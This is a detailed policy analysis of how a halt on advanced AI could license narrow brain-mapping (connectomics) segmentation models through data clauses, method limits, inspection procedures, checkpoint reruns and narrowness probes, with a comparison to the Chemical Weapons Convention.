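The proportion of synthetic shapes also matters. Rieger and colleagues measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The score was 93.9 percent with only real examples, 94.6 percent with a tenth of them replaced by synthetic ones, 93.7 percent with half replaced, and 66.7 percent with only synthetic examples. Synthetic shapes can therefore supplement proofread neurons but not replace them, so a licence that allowed synthetic data while restricting access to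 proofread neurons would not help much.

MoGen's shapes do not make the classifier any more general, because they all derive from proofread axons. But a laboratory could also generate synthetic training images with a large commercial image model, and its segmenter might pick up some of that model's abilities. A sensible rule would allow generated data only if the generator was trained on permitted data. The rule would also apply to Google's next idea, turning simulated neurons into synthetic electron-microscope images for training segmenters.

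MoGen also shows that counting chips and hours can overstate the computation a model used. It has only 10.7 million parameters, but a full training run took 16 Nvidia A100 chips about three weeks. Each chip peaks at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so the run could have used at most about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, nine times the proposed limit for one model. The actual total was probably much lower. If the network used every parameter for every point, a forward pass would take 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per shape. Training on 512 shapes in each of a million steps, with three times the computation of a forward pass, would take about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 5 × 10^20 after conversion from 32-bit arithmetic. An inspector who looked only at the maximum would refuse MoGen, so a laboratory that wanted to train a similar model should also submit a count of operations.

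### Images from other microscopes

An "electron microscopy only" rule would exclude LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), a method for mapping neurons with light that researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google published in 2025. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate structures closer than roughly 300 nanometres. The LICONN team embedded mouse brain tissue in a gel that swells about sixteenfold in each direction, which let the microscope resolve details less than 20 nanometres apart in the original tissue. They then traced the neurons with a flood-filling network. Rieger and colleagues cite LICONN alongside H01 and MICrONS as an example of connectomics.

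Excluding light-microscope images would be a real loss, particularly for emulation, because light microscopes can show which proteins are present at a synapse. A segmenter for LICONN images has the same task as one for electron-microscope images and is no easier to turn to other uses. There is also no reason to exclude X-ray images of neurons, which some laboratories produce. The model is narrow because its images show tissue, and the type of microscope matters very little.

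### Models pretrained on photographs

Photographs are far more plentiful than microscope images, and many laboratories now start from a model that someone else has pretrained on photographs. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Conrad and Narayan made the cleanest comparison, because they used the same network and training method for both kinds of image. Pretraining on CEM500K, a collection of electron-microscopy images, gave an average IoU 14 percent higher than pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On some tests, ImageNet pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

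In *FGNet*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for neurons. They started from SAM 2, a version of Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) that also works on video. SAM 2 loses fine detail because it shrinks images as it processes them, so they added a small network to recover that detail from the original image. After fine-tuning on mouse cortex, the combined system had a lower error than every system they compared it with, including those pretrained on electron-microscope images.

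| Test | Measure | No pretraining | Photographs | Electron-microscope images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM500K: mitochondria in five datasets | IoU, higher is better | 0.587 | 0.653 | 0.770 |
| CEM500K: synaptic clefts in fly brain | IoU, higher is better | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| FGNet: neurons in mouse cortex | Variation of information, lower is better | 0.884 | 0.797 | 0.931 |

The zero in the second row reflects a training schedule too short for a network without pretraining to learn to find anything so small. The third row gives the best system of each kind, and those systems differ in design as well as pretraining, so FGNet's advantage might come from its extra network rather than from the photographs. Li and colleagues put the improvement over the best earlier system at 12.5 percent, but their published scores give about 10 percent. The test block measured only about 27 cubic micrometres.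 On three volumes of fly brain, the improvement was between 0.7 and 3.7 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that left SAM 2's parameters unchanged and trained only the parts they had added. It scored 0.910, slightly worse than the best system without pretraining. A licence could, as a compromise, let laboratories use models trained on photographs without changing them, but on this evidence the laboratories would lose most of the benefit.

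Large models trained on photographs also do poorly at some simpler tasks. In *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?*, Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026) left three such models unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to outline mitochondria. The best two had an IoU of 0.717 on the public benchmark Lucchi++. Conrad and Narayan reached 0.895 on the same benchmark after pretraining on CEM500K. Even a network that kept most of its parameters at their random starting values scored 0.788. The two teams prepared the images differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the design of the network mattered more than the photographs.

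Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann improved all three models by adding a few trainable parameters to each. OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned photographs, was the weakest, with a score of 0.568, so excluding text from training would probably do little harm to brain mapping.

Pretraining on photographs seems to help more with other kinds of microscope image. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy at outlining whole cells by about 30 percent on the main test and by more on unfamiliar images. But those gains are relative to no pretraining, not to pretraining on microscope images, and whole cells have much simpler shapes than neurons.

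### Probe-EM and other adapted models

Without adaptation, general image models do very badly at tracing neurons. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original SAM on their three test volumes, its variation of information was between 4.7 and 5.5, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 for SegNeuron (lower is better). A version of SAM fine-tuned on electron-microscope images did worse than the original on two of the three volumes because it missed more of the neurons. SAM works on one flat image at a time, so a program had to match the outlines from one section to the next, and an error in any section broke the traced neuron.

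Adapted versions can still be useful for narrower jobs, partly because they need few labels. *SAM4EM* (2025) describes a way to adapt SAM to electron-microscope stacks with little labelled data. Zhuo and Belevich (2024), in *Segment Anything for Dendrites from Electron Microscopy*, fine-tuned SAM on healthy rat hippocampus. They report that the fine-tuned model outlined dendrites in diseased rat tissue and human tissue better than the original SAM did.

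*Probe-EM*, published in July 2026, uses an adapted model to help proofreaders. Its developers fine-tuned SAM 2 on EMNeuron and called the result NeuroSAM 2. A proofreader selects one fragment of a neuron, and the program looks for the others:

1. It traces the centre line of the fragment, goes to each loose end, and collects every other fragment within 500 nanometres.
2. If the break lies within a section, it marks points on one fragment and has NeuroSAM 2 outline the object there, then does the same starting from the other fragment. It repeats this five times and joins the two if the outlines overlap enough in, say, four of the five trials.
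3. If the break lies between sections, it treats the sections as frames of a video. NeuroSAM 2 follows the fragment through five frames, and the program joins any fragment that the moving outline covers well enough.
4. It repeats the search from each fragment it has added, and stops at any fragment with so many loose ends that it is probably a merge error.

The developers tested the program on a volume of the mouse suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region that controls daily rhythms. Three experienced proofreaders corrected five neurons each, and the average time fell from 38.1 to 24.6 minutes. The developers report a saving of 33.4 percent, the average of the three individual savings, which ranged from 19 to 45 percent. Accuracy also rose, though most of the gain came from one person. With so few people and neurons, the true saving could be quite different, but the result was measured from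 people at work, while the 157 person-years for MoGen is an estimate.

Fine-tuning on microscope images accounted for much of the program's accuracy. Plain SAM 2 had an F1 score of 0.467 for tracing bundles of axons and 0.310 for tracing neurons from the cell body. NeuroSAM 2, the fine-tuned version, scored 0.595 and 0.544. The developers also trained three competing methods on neurons from the same volume, and the best scored 0.571 and 0.293. Those methods had only 433 correct joins to learn from, so a laboratory with more proofread neurons might do better with them. On the axon bundles, the best competing method also made far fewer false joins than NeuroSAM 2.

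The developers call Probe-EM "training-free", but the term applies only to the step that decides which fragments to join. To adapt NeuroSAM 2 to its own tissue, a laboratory would have to fine-tune the model.

The proposed size limit would already exclude the largest version of SAM, and the data rule should probably exclude models trained on photographs by default, whatever their size. SAM 2 can outline people and vehicles in video, and it may keep some of that ability after fine-tuning on brain images. An inspector would have to test each adapted version to find out.

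The argument against refusing is that a model for outlining objects is far from a superintelligence. The authority could address most of this objection by examining each of the few widely used image models once and publishing a list of those that laboratories may adapt.

### A data clause

The following clause would admit the useful kinds of data and keep out the rest:

1. A laboratory may train a licensed model on microscope images of biological tissue, from any kind of microscope.
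2. It may also use labels that mark structures in those images, reconstructions made from the images, and corrections to those reconstructions. It may not use written text.
3. It may use images, shapes and labels that software has generated, but if a trained model generated them, that model must itself have been trained only on data that this clause allows.
4. It may start from an existing model only if that model meets the same conditions or is on the authority's published list.
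5. It must name every dataset and every starting model in its application, and keep copies for inspection.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a flood-filling network on a LICONN volume, which consists of light-microscope images of mouse cortex in which some colours show particular proteins. The first paragraph allows this, because the images show tissue and the extra colours are still images. It would also allow a hospital to train a model on slides of tumours, which have nothing to do with brain mapping. That is probably harmless, and the second paragraph would keep out the written reports that come with the slides. But to limit the licence to brain mapping, the authority would have to limit the model's outputs too.

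A laboratory might want to fine-tune NeuroSAM 2 on electron-microscope images of a macaque brain. The fourth paragraph rules this out because NeuroSAM 2 began as SAM 2, which Meta trained on photographs and videos. The laboratory would have to wait until SAM 2 was on the published list, or start from a model such as SegNeuron. Under the simple rule, an officer might approve the run, because the laboratory could truthfully state that it used only electron-microscope images.

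**Electron-microscope images of materials.** UniParser's *EM3M Seg* is a model that outlines structures in electron-microscope images of materials. It satisfies the simple rule but has no connection with brains. The clause would exclude it because metal is not biological tissue. Most work of this kind is harmless and could have its own licence. But chipmakers also inspect their products with electron microscopes, and the MIRI draft agreement restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, so a brain-mapping licence should not cover models for materials images by accident.

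## Limiting methods: architectures, outputs and new algorithms

The data clause would still admit a model that grades tumours or one that invents pictures of brain tissue, so a licence for brain mapping needs some limit on methods as well. A drafter could write that limit in four ways:

- approve a list of architectures (network designs) and freeze it on the day the halt begins
- restrict outputs to voxel labels, scores for joining or cutting fragments, and synapse positions
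- ban language, tool use and actions
- leave known methods alone and have officials review each new algorithm

Much of the case for a strict limit rests on spillover, the spread of a method from harmless to dangerous work. Brain mapping has one well-documented example, the U-Net, and the original papers show how it spread.

### From neuron images to image generators

In 2012 the organisers of a contest released 30 electron-microscope images of a fruit-fly larva's nerve cord, in which people had marked every cell membrane. Contestants had to find the membranes in 30 more. Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues describe the winning entry in *Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images*. Each of their networks took a square window of the image, 65 or 95 pixels wide, and returned the probability that its centre pixel was membrane. They ran four such networks on every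 pixel and averaged the results. Their pixel error was lower than a second human expert's (0.060 against 0.067), but their Rand error was higher (0.048 against 0.027).

Running a network once per pixel is slow. The 30 test images took 10 to 30 minutes on four graphics cards, or 20 to 60 seconds per image. The window size was also a compromise, because a large window blurred the exact position of a membrane and a small one left out the surroundings.

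In *U-Net*, Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) removed both problems with a network that labels all the pixels of an image tile at once. The network saves fine detail before it shrinks the image, so it can use the surroundings without losing the exact position of a membrane. They trained it on the same 30 images, warping them at random to make up for the small number. The Rand error fell from 0.050 to 0.038, and the warping error, which reflects splits and mergers, fell from 0.000420 to 0.000353. Training took ten hours on one graphics card, and segmenting an image took less than a second. They published the code and the trained networks, and wrote that they were sure the design would suit many more tasks.

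Others soon used the U-Net outside biology. *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020) mentions a system for extracting roads from images. The design reached image generation through OpenAI, where Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues improved a network that generates a picture one pixel at a time (*PixelCNN++*, 2017). They shrank the image inside the network so that it could capture larger structures with little computation. Shrinking loses detail, so they added shortcuts from early layers to the matching late ones, and noted that the result resembled the U-Net. When they removed the shortcuts, the network failed to train.

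Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, built on that network. In their appendix they call it a U-Net and cite Ronneberger and colleagues. They used it for diffusion, a way of generating images by removing noise:

1. The developers take a training image x₀, random noise ε of the same size, and a step number t between 1 and 1,000.
2. They mix the two, with a weight ᾱ_t that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last:

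   x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

3. The network receives x_t and t and returns an estimate of ε. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise.
4. To generate a picture, the developers start from pure noise and remove a little of the estimated noise at each of the 1,000 steps.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, the weight is 0.25 and the noise drawn for that pixel is −1. The mixed value is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.87 × 1 = −0.57. The network receives −0.57 at that position and should return the noise value, −1.

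A diffusion network therefore has to output a number for every pixel, using both fine detail and the surrounding context. Tracing membranes requires the same, which is probably why an architecture designed for segmenting neurons worked so well for generating images.

According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Dhariwal and Nichol then refined the U-Net until a diffusion model outperformed generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, on ImageNet photographs. Another team ran the U-Net on compressed versions of images and added layers that let other inputs, such as text, steer it. That design underlies Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

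### Whether general AI needed the U-Net

One objection is that developers of image generators would have found such a design anyway. The papers give this a good deal of support, because brain mapping took most of the parts from general computer vision before it contributed anything in return. Cireşan and colleagues describe their network as a generic image classifier that they had not tailored to neurons. Earlier versions had recognised handwritten digits, toys and faces, and the fast code for graphics cards came from that work. Ronneberger and colleagues extended the "fully convolutional network", which another team had published in 2014.

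Salimans and colleagues compare their structure to two precedents, the U-Net and an image-generating model that Kingma and colleagues published in 2016. They added the shortcuts to recover detail lost when the network shrinks images, a problem anyone building such a network would have met. They report that dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area, performed equally well but required more computation.

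Another team had already generated images by removing noise with a different network, RefineNet. It scored 25.32 on a standard set of small photographs, against 3.17 for Ho and colleagues, where lower is better. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, but they also changed how they added noise and how they trained the sampling procedure, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the U-Net. RefineNet was also designed for segmentation, though of photographs. Its use here weakens the claim that image generation needed neuroscience and strengthens the claim that it needed segmentation research.

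The U-Net may have brought good image generators forward by a year or two, possibly much less. The five years between the two papers are how long the idea took to spread, which is weak evidence of how long others would have needed to find it. Developers have since begun to replace the U-Net. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that early attempts to use transformers for diffusion could not rival U-Nets, but that later ones produced better images with a similar amount of computation.

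The transformer is a stronger example of spillover than the U-Net. Its designers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, a narrow task by most standards, and it became the basis of general language models. Translation was already a language task, however, so the new use was closely related to the original one. The U-Net spread from one kind of image to another, and today's language models don't depend on it. Its history shows that methods spread from brain mapping to other fields, but gives little reason to think that they bring superintelligence much closer.

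### A frozen list of architectures

Of the four limits, only a frozen list could have stopped this spillover from starting. A list frozen in 2014 would have kept the U-Net out of both image generation and brain mapping. Four of the five trained modules in Mohinta and colleagues' Catena suite use U-Nets, for neurons, synapses, mitochondria and microtubules. Flood-filling networks, introduced in 2016, would also have been illegal.

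A list frozen today would do less immediate damage, because it could include every current design, but it would stop laboratories from using anything better until the halt ended. If the halt lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might have to, brain mappers in the 2040s would still be using methods from the 2020s.

The authority would learn little from a model's architecture about whether the model is narrow. U-Nets can trace axons or generate images, and transformers can write essays or check neuron tracings. MoGen, which generates neuron shapes, uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. A single task can also be done with several architectures. *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2024) lists U-Nets, two kinds of transformer and state-space models (which process a long sequence by updating a running summary) as networks for diffusion alone.

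Size would not separate the two uses either. Ho and colleagues' smallest image generator has 35.7 million parameters, slightly fewer than the segmenter SegNeuron. They trained it for 10.6 hours on hardware they compare to eight Nvidia V100 chips. At a peak of about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the run used at most 4 × 10^19 FLOP, well below the proposed limit of 10^21. An architecture list that included the U-Net would not stop a laboratory from training this model, but the data clause would, because the model learned from photographs.

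Officials would also have to decide how detailed the list should be. Ho and colleagues replaced one method of normalisation (rescaling values between layers) with another and added attention, the operation at the centre of transformers, but still called the network a U-Net. Mohinta and colleagues added optional normalisation to Catena's U-Nets to keep training stable with larger batches. An entry for "U-Net" alone would cover both changes, but if it also specified the normalisation, Catena's small fix would become an unapproved architecture. *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (2024) describes hybrids that combine a U-Net with a transformer, and it is unclear how the list would classify them.

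### A limit on outputs

An output limit restricts what a network can produce, regardless of its internal design. The table shows how current models fare under the strict version, which allows only the three outputs. For comparison, it also gives their results under an architecture list that officials might compile from Catena, since the suite covers most of the pipeline.

| Model | Output | On a list compiled from Catena | Within the three permitted outputs |
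|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity network | Strength of links between voxels | Yes | Yes |
| Catena's segmenter | Links, plus the size, elongation and direction of the neuron around each voxel | Yes | No |
| Synful | Receiving sides of synapses, with arrows to the sending sides | Yes | Yes |
| Catena's transmitter classifier | The chemical that a synapse releases | Yes | No |
| Flood-filling network | Mask of one neuron | No | Yes |
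| Vision-transformer proofreader | Decision on a join or cut | No | Yes |
| PATHFINDER's shape classifier | Score for a proposed join | No | Yes |
| NeuroSAM 2 | Outline of an object | No | Yes |
| MoGen | Synthetic neuron shapes | No | No |
| Gap-repair model | Images of missing tissue | Depends on the design | No |

Networks that align images would also fail the strict output limit, because they return shifts. Lengthening the list of outputs would easily fix most of these failures. A harder problem is that an inspector who compared only output formats could not tell a segmenter from an image generator, because every output is an array of numbers. An affinity network returns three numbers for each voxel, one for each axis, and Ho and colleagues' image generator returns three for each pixel, one for each colour.

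A segmenter differs from the image generator in its training target, which is what developers compare the model's output with during training. The segmenter's target is a marking on the tissue, such as "these two voxels belong to the same cell". The image generator's target is the noise added to a photograph. An output limit should therefore regulate targets, which are written in the training code.

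Capping the number of possible answers would not reliably exclude language models. A cap of a hundred would allow the transmitter classifier, which chooses among a handful of chemicals, and exclude a language model that chooses the next word among tens of thousands. But it would also allow a language model that works letter by letter, with about thirty choices. The data clause would stop that model because it excludes text.

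A rule that allowed only markings as targets would be too strict, because it would exclude both SegNeuron's pretraining and gap repair, which use images as targets. The licence can allow images and shapes of nervous tissue as targets because, under the data clause, such a model could at worst produce a convincing picture of a brain that doesn't exist.

An output limit would not reduce spillover. The 2015 U-Net returned membrane probabilities, so it would easily have met the limit, and its design would still have spread from the published paper, as it did.

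### A ban on language, tools and actions

A ban on models that produce language, use tools or take actions would allow all ten models in the table. It would rule out chatbots, programs that write code, and agents that operate other software. It would still allow image generators, protein models and any other model that doesn't output words or commands, so it could not be the only limit on methods.

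A limit on outputs adds one useful restriction to the data clause, which allows laboratories to train on corrections to reconstructions. Under the data clause alone, a laboratory could record every movement and click its proofreaders make in the viewer and train a model to reproduce the sequence. The result would be a small agent that operates software. It would probably be harmless, but it is closer to general AI than anything else a segmentation laboratory is likely to build, and an authority could reasonably want a separate application for it.

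Drafters would need to define "action" carefully. A flood-filling network's output determines where the program moves the field of view next, and a strict reader might call that choosing an action. The same reader might object to the software that made some of the edits to the mouse volume. Scher and colleagues' definition of AI includes systems that take actions in "cyber domains", which makes this reading plausible. A safer wording would let a model move through the images and edit the reconstruction with fixed commands to join or cut, but control nothing else. This would exclude a model used to make a microscope photograph a damaged section again, though the authority could add that use to the permitted list if laboratories asked for it.

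The ban would also prevent a laboratory from fine-tuning a general language model to help its proofreaders, though not from running one.

### Reviewing new algorithms

Case-by-case review is the most flexible limit and depends most on the reviewers. The MIRI draft agreement would assign it to its Research Controls division. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which routinely decides which facts count as nuclear secrets. They also cite less reassuring precedents. The United States classed cryptography as a defence article and used arms-export rules to hold back its private development until 1996. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. Cryptography is now part of ordinary commerce, and a reviewer of AI methods could likewise restrict a general technique for too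 long.

Reviewers could also err by approving a method whose important use comes later. In 2015, a reviewer of the U-Net paper would have found a network tested on three sets of microscope images. It needed few labelled images and ran much faster than its predecessor. The draft's research restrictions target efficiency gains, but only in general-purpose AI, which the paper did not address. The reviewer would have approved it, and that would have been sensible on the evidence available. The important use came five years later, through an intermediate paper on a different kind of model.

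Review would work better on discoveries whose wider use is obvious, such as a way to train any network with a third of the computation. The MIRI draft also requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted methods. A neuroscientist could use this channel without first deciding how serious the discovery was.

How much review burdens laboratories depends mostly on when it happens. If they had to wait for approval before training, every new idea would delay a reconstruction. Review before publication would burden them much less, and it would still come in time because a new design can't help outsiders until they learn of it. A laboratory could train with the design immediately on its own tissue and submit the description before publishing. Google is harder to handle because a method could pass from its segmentation team to its general models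 without being published. For Google, the authority could require review before training or rely on the draft's embedded auditors.

A halt can also block spillover by restricting the methods that general models use. Under the draft, general models above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the approved list, so developers could not lawfully use a successor to the U-Net in one until officials had approved it. Freezing segmentation methods would therefore add protection only against developers who break the rules or train below the threshold.

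### Choosing a limit

The output limit gives the most protection for the burden it places on laboratories, as long as it covers training targets. It keeps a licensed model to one family of tasks, and a laboratory can comply by naming its targets in the application. The ban on language, tools and actions is even less burdensome but adds little to the data clause. A frozen list would be the most burdensome limit and the worst at separating narrow models from general ones. Review before publication would cause some delay, but only when a laboratory had invented something.

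A method clause could read as follows:

1. A laboratory may train a licensed model to predict the position, shape, identity or connections of structures in nervous tissue, the shifts that align its images, and whether to join or cut fragments of a reconstruction.
2. It may also train a model to restore or generate images and shapes of nervous tissue for use in reconstruction.
3. The model may not produce language, and it may not control anything except the reconstruction software.
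4. The laboratory may use any architecture. Before publishing a new one, it must send the authority a description, and it may publish after thirty days unless the authority objects.

The hospital's tumour model would not meet the conditions in the first paragraph, because it predicts a disease and its slides need not show nervous tissue. A laboratory that replaced the U-Net in its affinity network with a state-space model could start training the same day, because the training target would be the same. It would have to send the authority a description only if it had designed something new and wanted to publish it.

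## Testing that a model is narrow and checking the declared training run

The limits on size, data and methods are useful only if someone can check that a laboratory has followed them. Brain-mapping models are unusually easy to check because they are small. An inspector with one H100 chip could repeat the entire training run of an ordinary segmenter in about half a day.

### From application to renewal

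The MIRI draft agreement has no licence for small scientific models, but an authority could adapt the terms that Scher and colleagues wrote for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. No international body exists to apply them. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders asked UN member states in September to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their statement is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it. A national agency could issue the licences instead, and the MIRI draft already requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics.

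The procedure could run as follows:

1. **Application.** The laboratory describes the tissue and the purpose, and lists the models it plans to train. For each one it submits the training code, the training target, the datasets, any starting model and the expected FLOP. It gives both a count of operations and the ceiling calculated from chips and hours.
2. **Start.** The agency compares the application with the limits. The laboratory may begin after ten working days unless the agency objects.
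3. **Training.** The laboratory regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network as it stands at that moment. It also records the order in which the network saw the examples. It reports any new dataset or target before using it.
4. **Completion.** The laboratory submits the finished network and the FLOP actually used. The agency tests the network and reruns part of the training.
5. **Renewal.** Once a year the laboratory reports what it trained. Renewal covers fine-tuning on new volumes for the same purpose, while a new purpose needs a new application.

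Software could produce most of these records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that runs a training job and returns the model with a signed list of what went into it. The list includes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can recompute the hashes to confirm that the files on the laboratory's disk are the ones the job used. The system currently handles only classification and regression on tables and two-dimensional images, so a brain-mapping version would need further work. A matching hash doesn't show that a file contains images of brain tissue, so someone still has to open the file and check.

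### Inspection terms for a small run

Scher and colleagues designed their terms for training runs that could cost up to a million dollars. A small laboratory could meet some of these terms at almost no cost, but meeting others would take longer than the training itself.

| Term in the MIRI draft | For a segmenter under 10^21 FLOP | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all code and an estimate of FLOP | Keep | The laboratory has both already |
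| Supervised access to all training data | Keep | Hand-labelled blocks are small; those for the zebra finch would fill about 130 megabytes |
| Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Replace with notice and a right to object | The inspectors' journey could take longer than the run |
| No removal of data or storage devices by inspectors | Keep | It protects patients' data and unpublished images |
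| Checkpoints and the final model on request | Keep | Each file takes a few megabytes |
| Approval of small changes before training | Widen to any change that leaves the data, target and limits alone | Developers adjust settings constantly |
| Power to pause a run | Keep, on narrower grounds | A laboratory can resume from its last checkpoint |

The power to pause training runs needs the most care. The MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A segmenter that traces axons better than expected should not count as worrisome. The agency could limit its grounds for a pause to undeclared data, an undeclared target or an exceeded limit. A pause could lapse after thirty days unless the agency gave its reasons in writing. The agency should not be able to pause every flood-filling network because one laboratory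 broke the rules.

Other proposals also give more weight to inspectors than to paperwork. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four require approval before training, three provide for rerunning declared work, and only two license developers or users. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start work immediately, but inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. An agency overseeing many small laboratories would do better to visit a few at random.

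Al Ramiah and colleagues compare controls that block a violation in advance to employers withholding tax from wages, and later checks to tax audits. An authority needs advance controls for general models, because a dangerous model may do harm as soon as it exists. But an improperly trained segmenter would do little harm before an audit found it.

### Small quantities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

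Arms control offers a precedent for this kind of graded permission. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places sarin, VX and other chemicals with few peaceful uses on a list called Schedule 1. Countries may still make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons. The oversight depends on the amount and the purpose:

| Production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Permission | Oversight under the treaty |
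|---|---|---|
| Under 100 grams a year at one laboratory, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | No approval required by the treaty | No declaration or routine inspection |
| From 100 grams to 10 kilograms a year at one facility, for the same purposes | The government approves the facility | Declarations and inspections |
| Up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes | The government approves one facility | Declarations and inspections |
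| Larger amounts | One government-approved "single small-scale facility" per country | Declarations, inspections and limits on equipment |

A country may never hold more than one tonne in total for all these purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres.

The treaty counts everything a facility makes in a year, not each batch, and the proposed project limit for segmentation adds up training runs in the same way. Purpose matters as much as quantity under the treaty, since a laboratory that works on protection gets no exemption even for a gram. The treaty also bases the number and intensity of inspections on the risk from the chemicals, the facility and the work done there. On that principle, inspectors would visit Google, which also trains general models, more often than a university laboratory with one server.

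A halt could use the same tiers. A laboratory whose training totalled less than 10^20 FLOP a year could train without a licence, as long as it kept to the data and method clauses. That allowance would cover five runs as large as the longer one on the Theta supercomputer. A laboratory between that level and the project limit of 10^22 FLOP would need a licence, and anything larger would need an individual decision.

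The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker in two respects. A laboratory cannot copy 100 grams of a chemical, but anyone can copy a published network, so limiting how much each laboratory trains does not limit how widely its models spread. The treaty's quantities have also stayed sensible for decades because the toxicity of a chemical such as sarin does not change. But a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so an authority would have to review its tiers regularly.

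### Rerunning part of the training

An inspector can check a declared run by repeating pieces of it. As Scher (2025) explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, if a small piece of the work checks out, the rest probably does too. Scher also cautioned that such methods are still at an early stage. For a segmenter, the check has four steps:

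1. The inspector picks pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
2. The inspector loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and runs the declared code on the declared examples.
3. The inspector compares the result with the later checkpoint.
4. The inspector confirms that the first checkpoint matches the declared starting point, and that the last one matches the finished network.

If a fraction f of the intervals between checkpoints contains undeclared training, and the inspector reruns k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

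P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With a tenth of the intervals affected and 20 rerun, the chance is 88 percent. With 2 percent affected, it falls to 33 percent.

The check takes little storage or computing time. The longer Theta run had 8,317 steps, so a checkpoint every ten steps would give about 830 intervals. The network has about 660,000 weights, and at four bytes each all the checkpoints would fit in about 2 gigabytes. Some training methods also keep running averages for every weight, which would roughly triple the storage. Rerunning 20 intervals would take an H100 at half speed about 16 minutes.

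Even if a laboratory declares its training run accurately, a rerun will rarely match it to the last digit, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The agency would therefore have to allow a margin, which it could set by rerunning the same interval of training several times on different machines. A successful check covers only the network that the laboratory submitted, so it doesn't show that the laboratory trained no others.

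### A test of narrowness

Rerunning the declared training shows how a network was made, but inspectors need a narrowness test to find out what else it could do. The inspector first looks at the inputs and outputs. A network that accepts only blocks of voxels and returns affinities cannot converse, whatever its parameters are. The inspector then checks whether it has learned general visual abilities that someone could use for something else.

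Researchers often answer this kind of question with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on the values inside a frozen network. A licensing agency could use one as follows:

1. It freezes the submitted network, so that nothing in it can change.
2. It prepares two networks of the same design for comparison. One has random parameters, and the agency has trained the other on photographs.
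3. It feeds all three the same photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. A segmenter expects a grey three-dimensional block, so the agency removes the colour and repeats each picture through the depth of the block.
4. For each photograph it averages the values in one layer over all positions, which gives a short list of numbers, h. The classifier gives each category a score, w · h + b, and picks the highest. Only w and b are trained.
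5. It repeats this for several layers and records the share of new photographs that each classifier gets right.

The agency can then place the submitted network on a scale between the other two:

N = (A_model − A_untrained) / (A_photo − A_untrained)

Here A is the accuracy of each classifier. A network scores 0 if it is no more useful for photographs than an untrained one, and 1 if it is as useful as the network trained on photographs.

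One H100 at half speed would take about 17 seconds to run a network with Theta's design on the whole set for all three versions. Training the comparison network on photographs for a hundred passes would take less than half an hour. PATHFINDER's shape classifier doesn't take images, so the agency would need a set of everyday shapes for it, such as furniture and vehicles.

Testing a network with its parameters frozen can miss some of its value for other tasks, so the agency should also measure how much further training an unrelated task needs. It would train the submitted network and the untrained one on photographs, letting all the parameters change, and record how many FLOP each needs to reach the same accuracy. If the untrained network needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the submitted one needs 10^17, the submitted network has a twofold head start, but this saves only 10^17 FLOP, a few minutes on one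 H100.

The amount of compute that a segmenter saves someone training another model matters more than the proportion it saves. Someone with the same data could get the same head start by repeating the segmenter's original training, so the head start saves at most the compute used in that training. The proposed limit caps that at 10^21 FLOP, even for a segmenter that fails the narrowness test.

### What a probe can detect

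Published results suggest that a probe applied to the right layer would detect a network trained on photographs. In 2017 Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros reported probe results for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the probes sorted correctly into ImageNet's thousand categories.

| Layer | Untrained | Trained on photographs without labels | Trained on labelled photographs |
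|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.6 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Third | 16.9 | 35.4 | 44.2 |
| Fifth | 14.1 | 32.8 | 50.5 |

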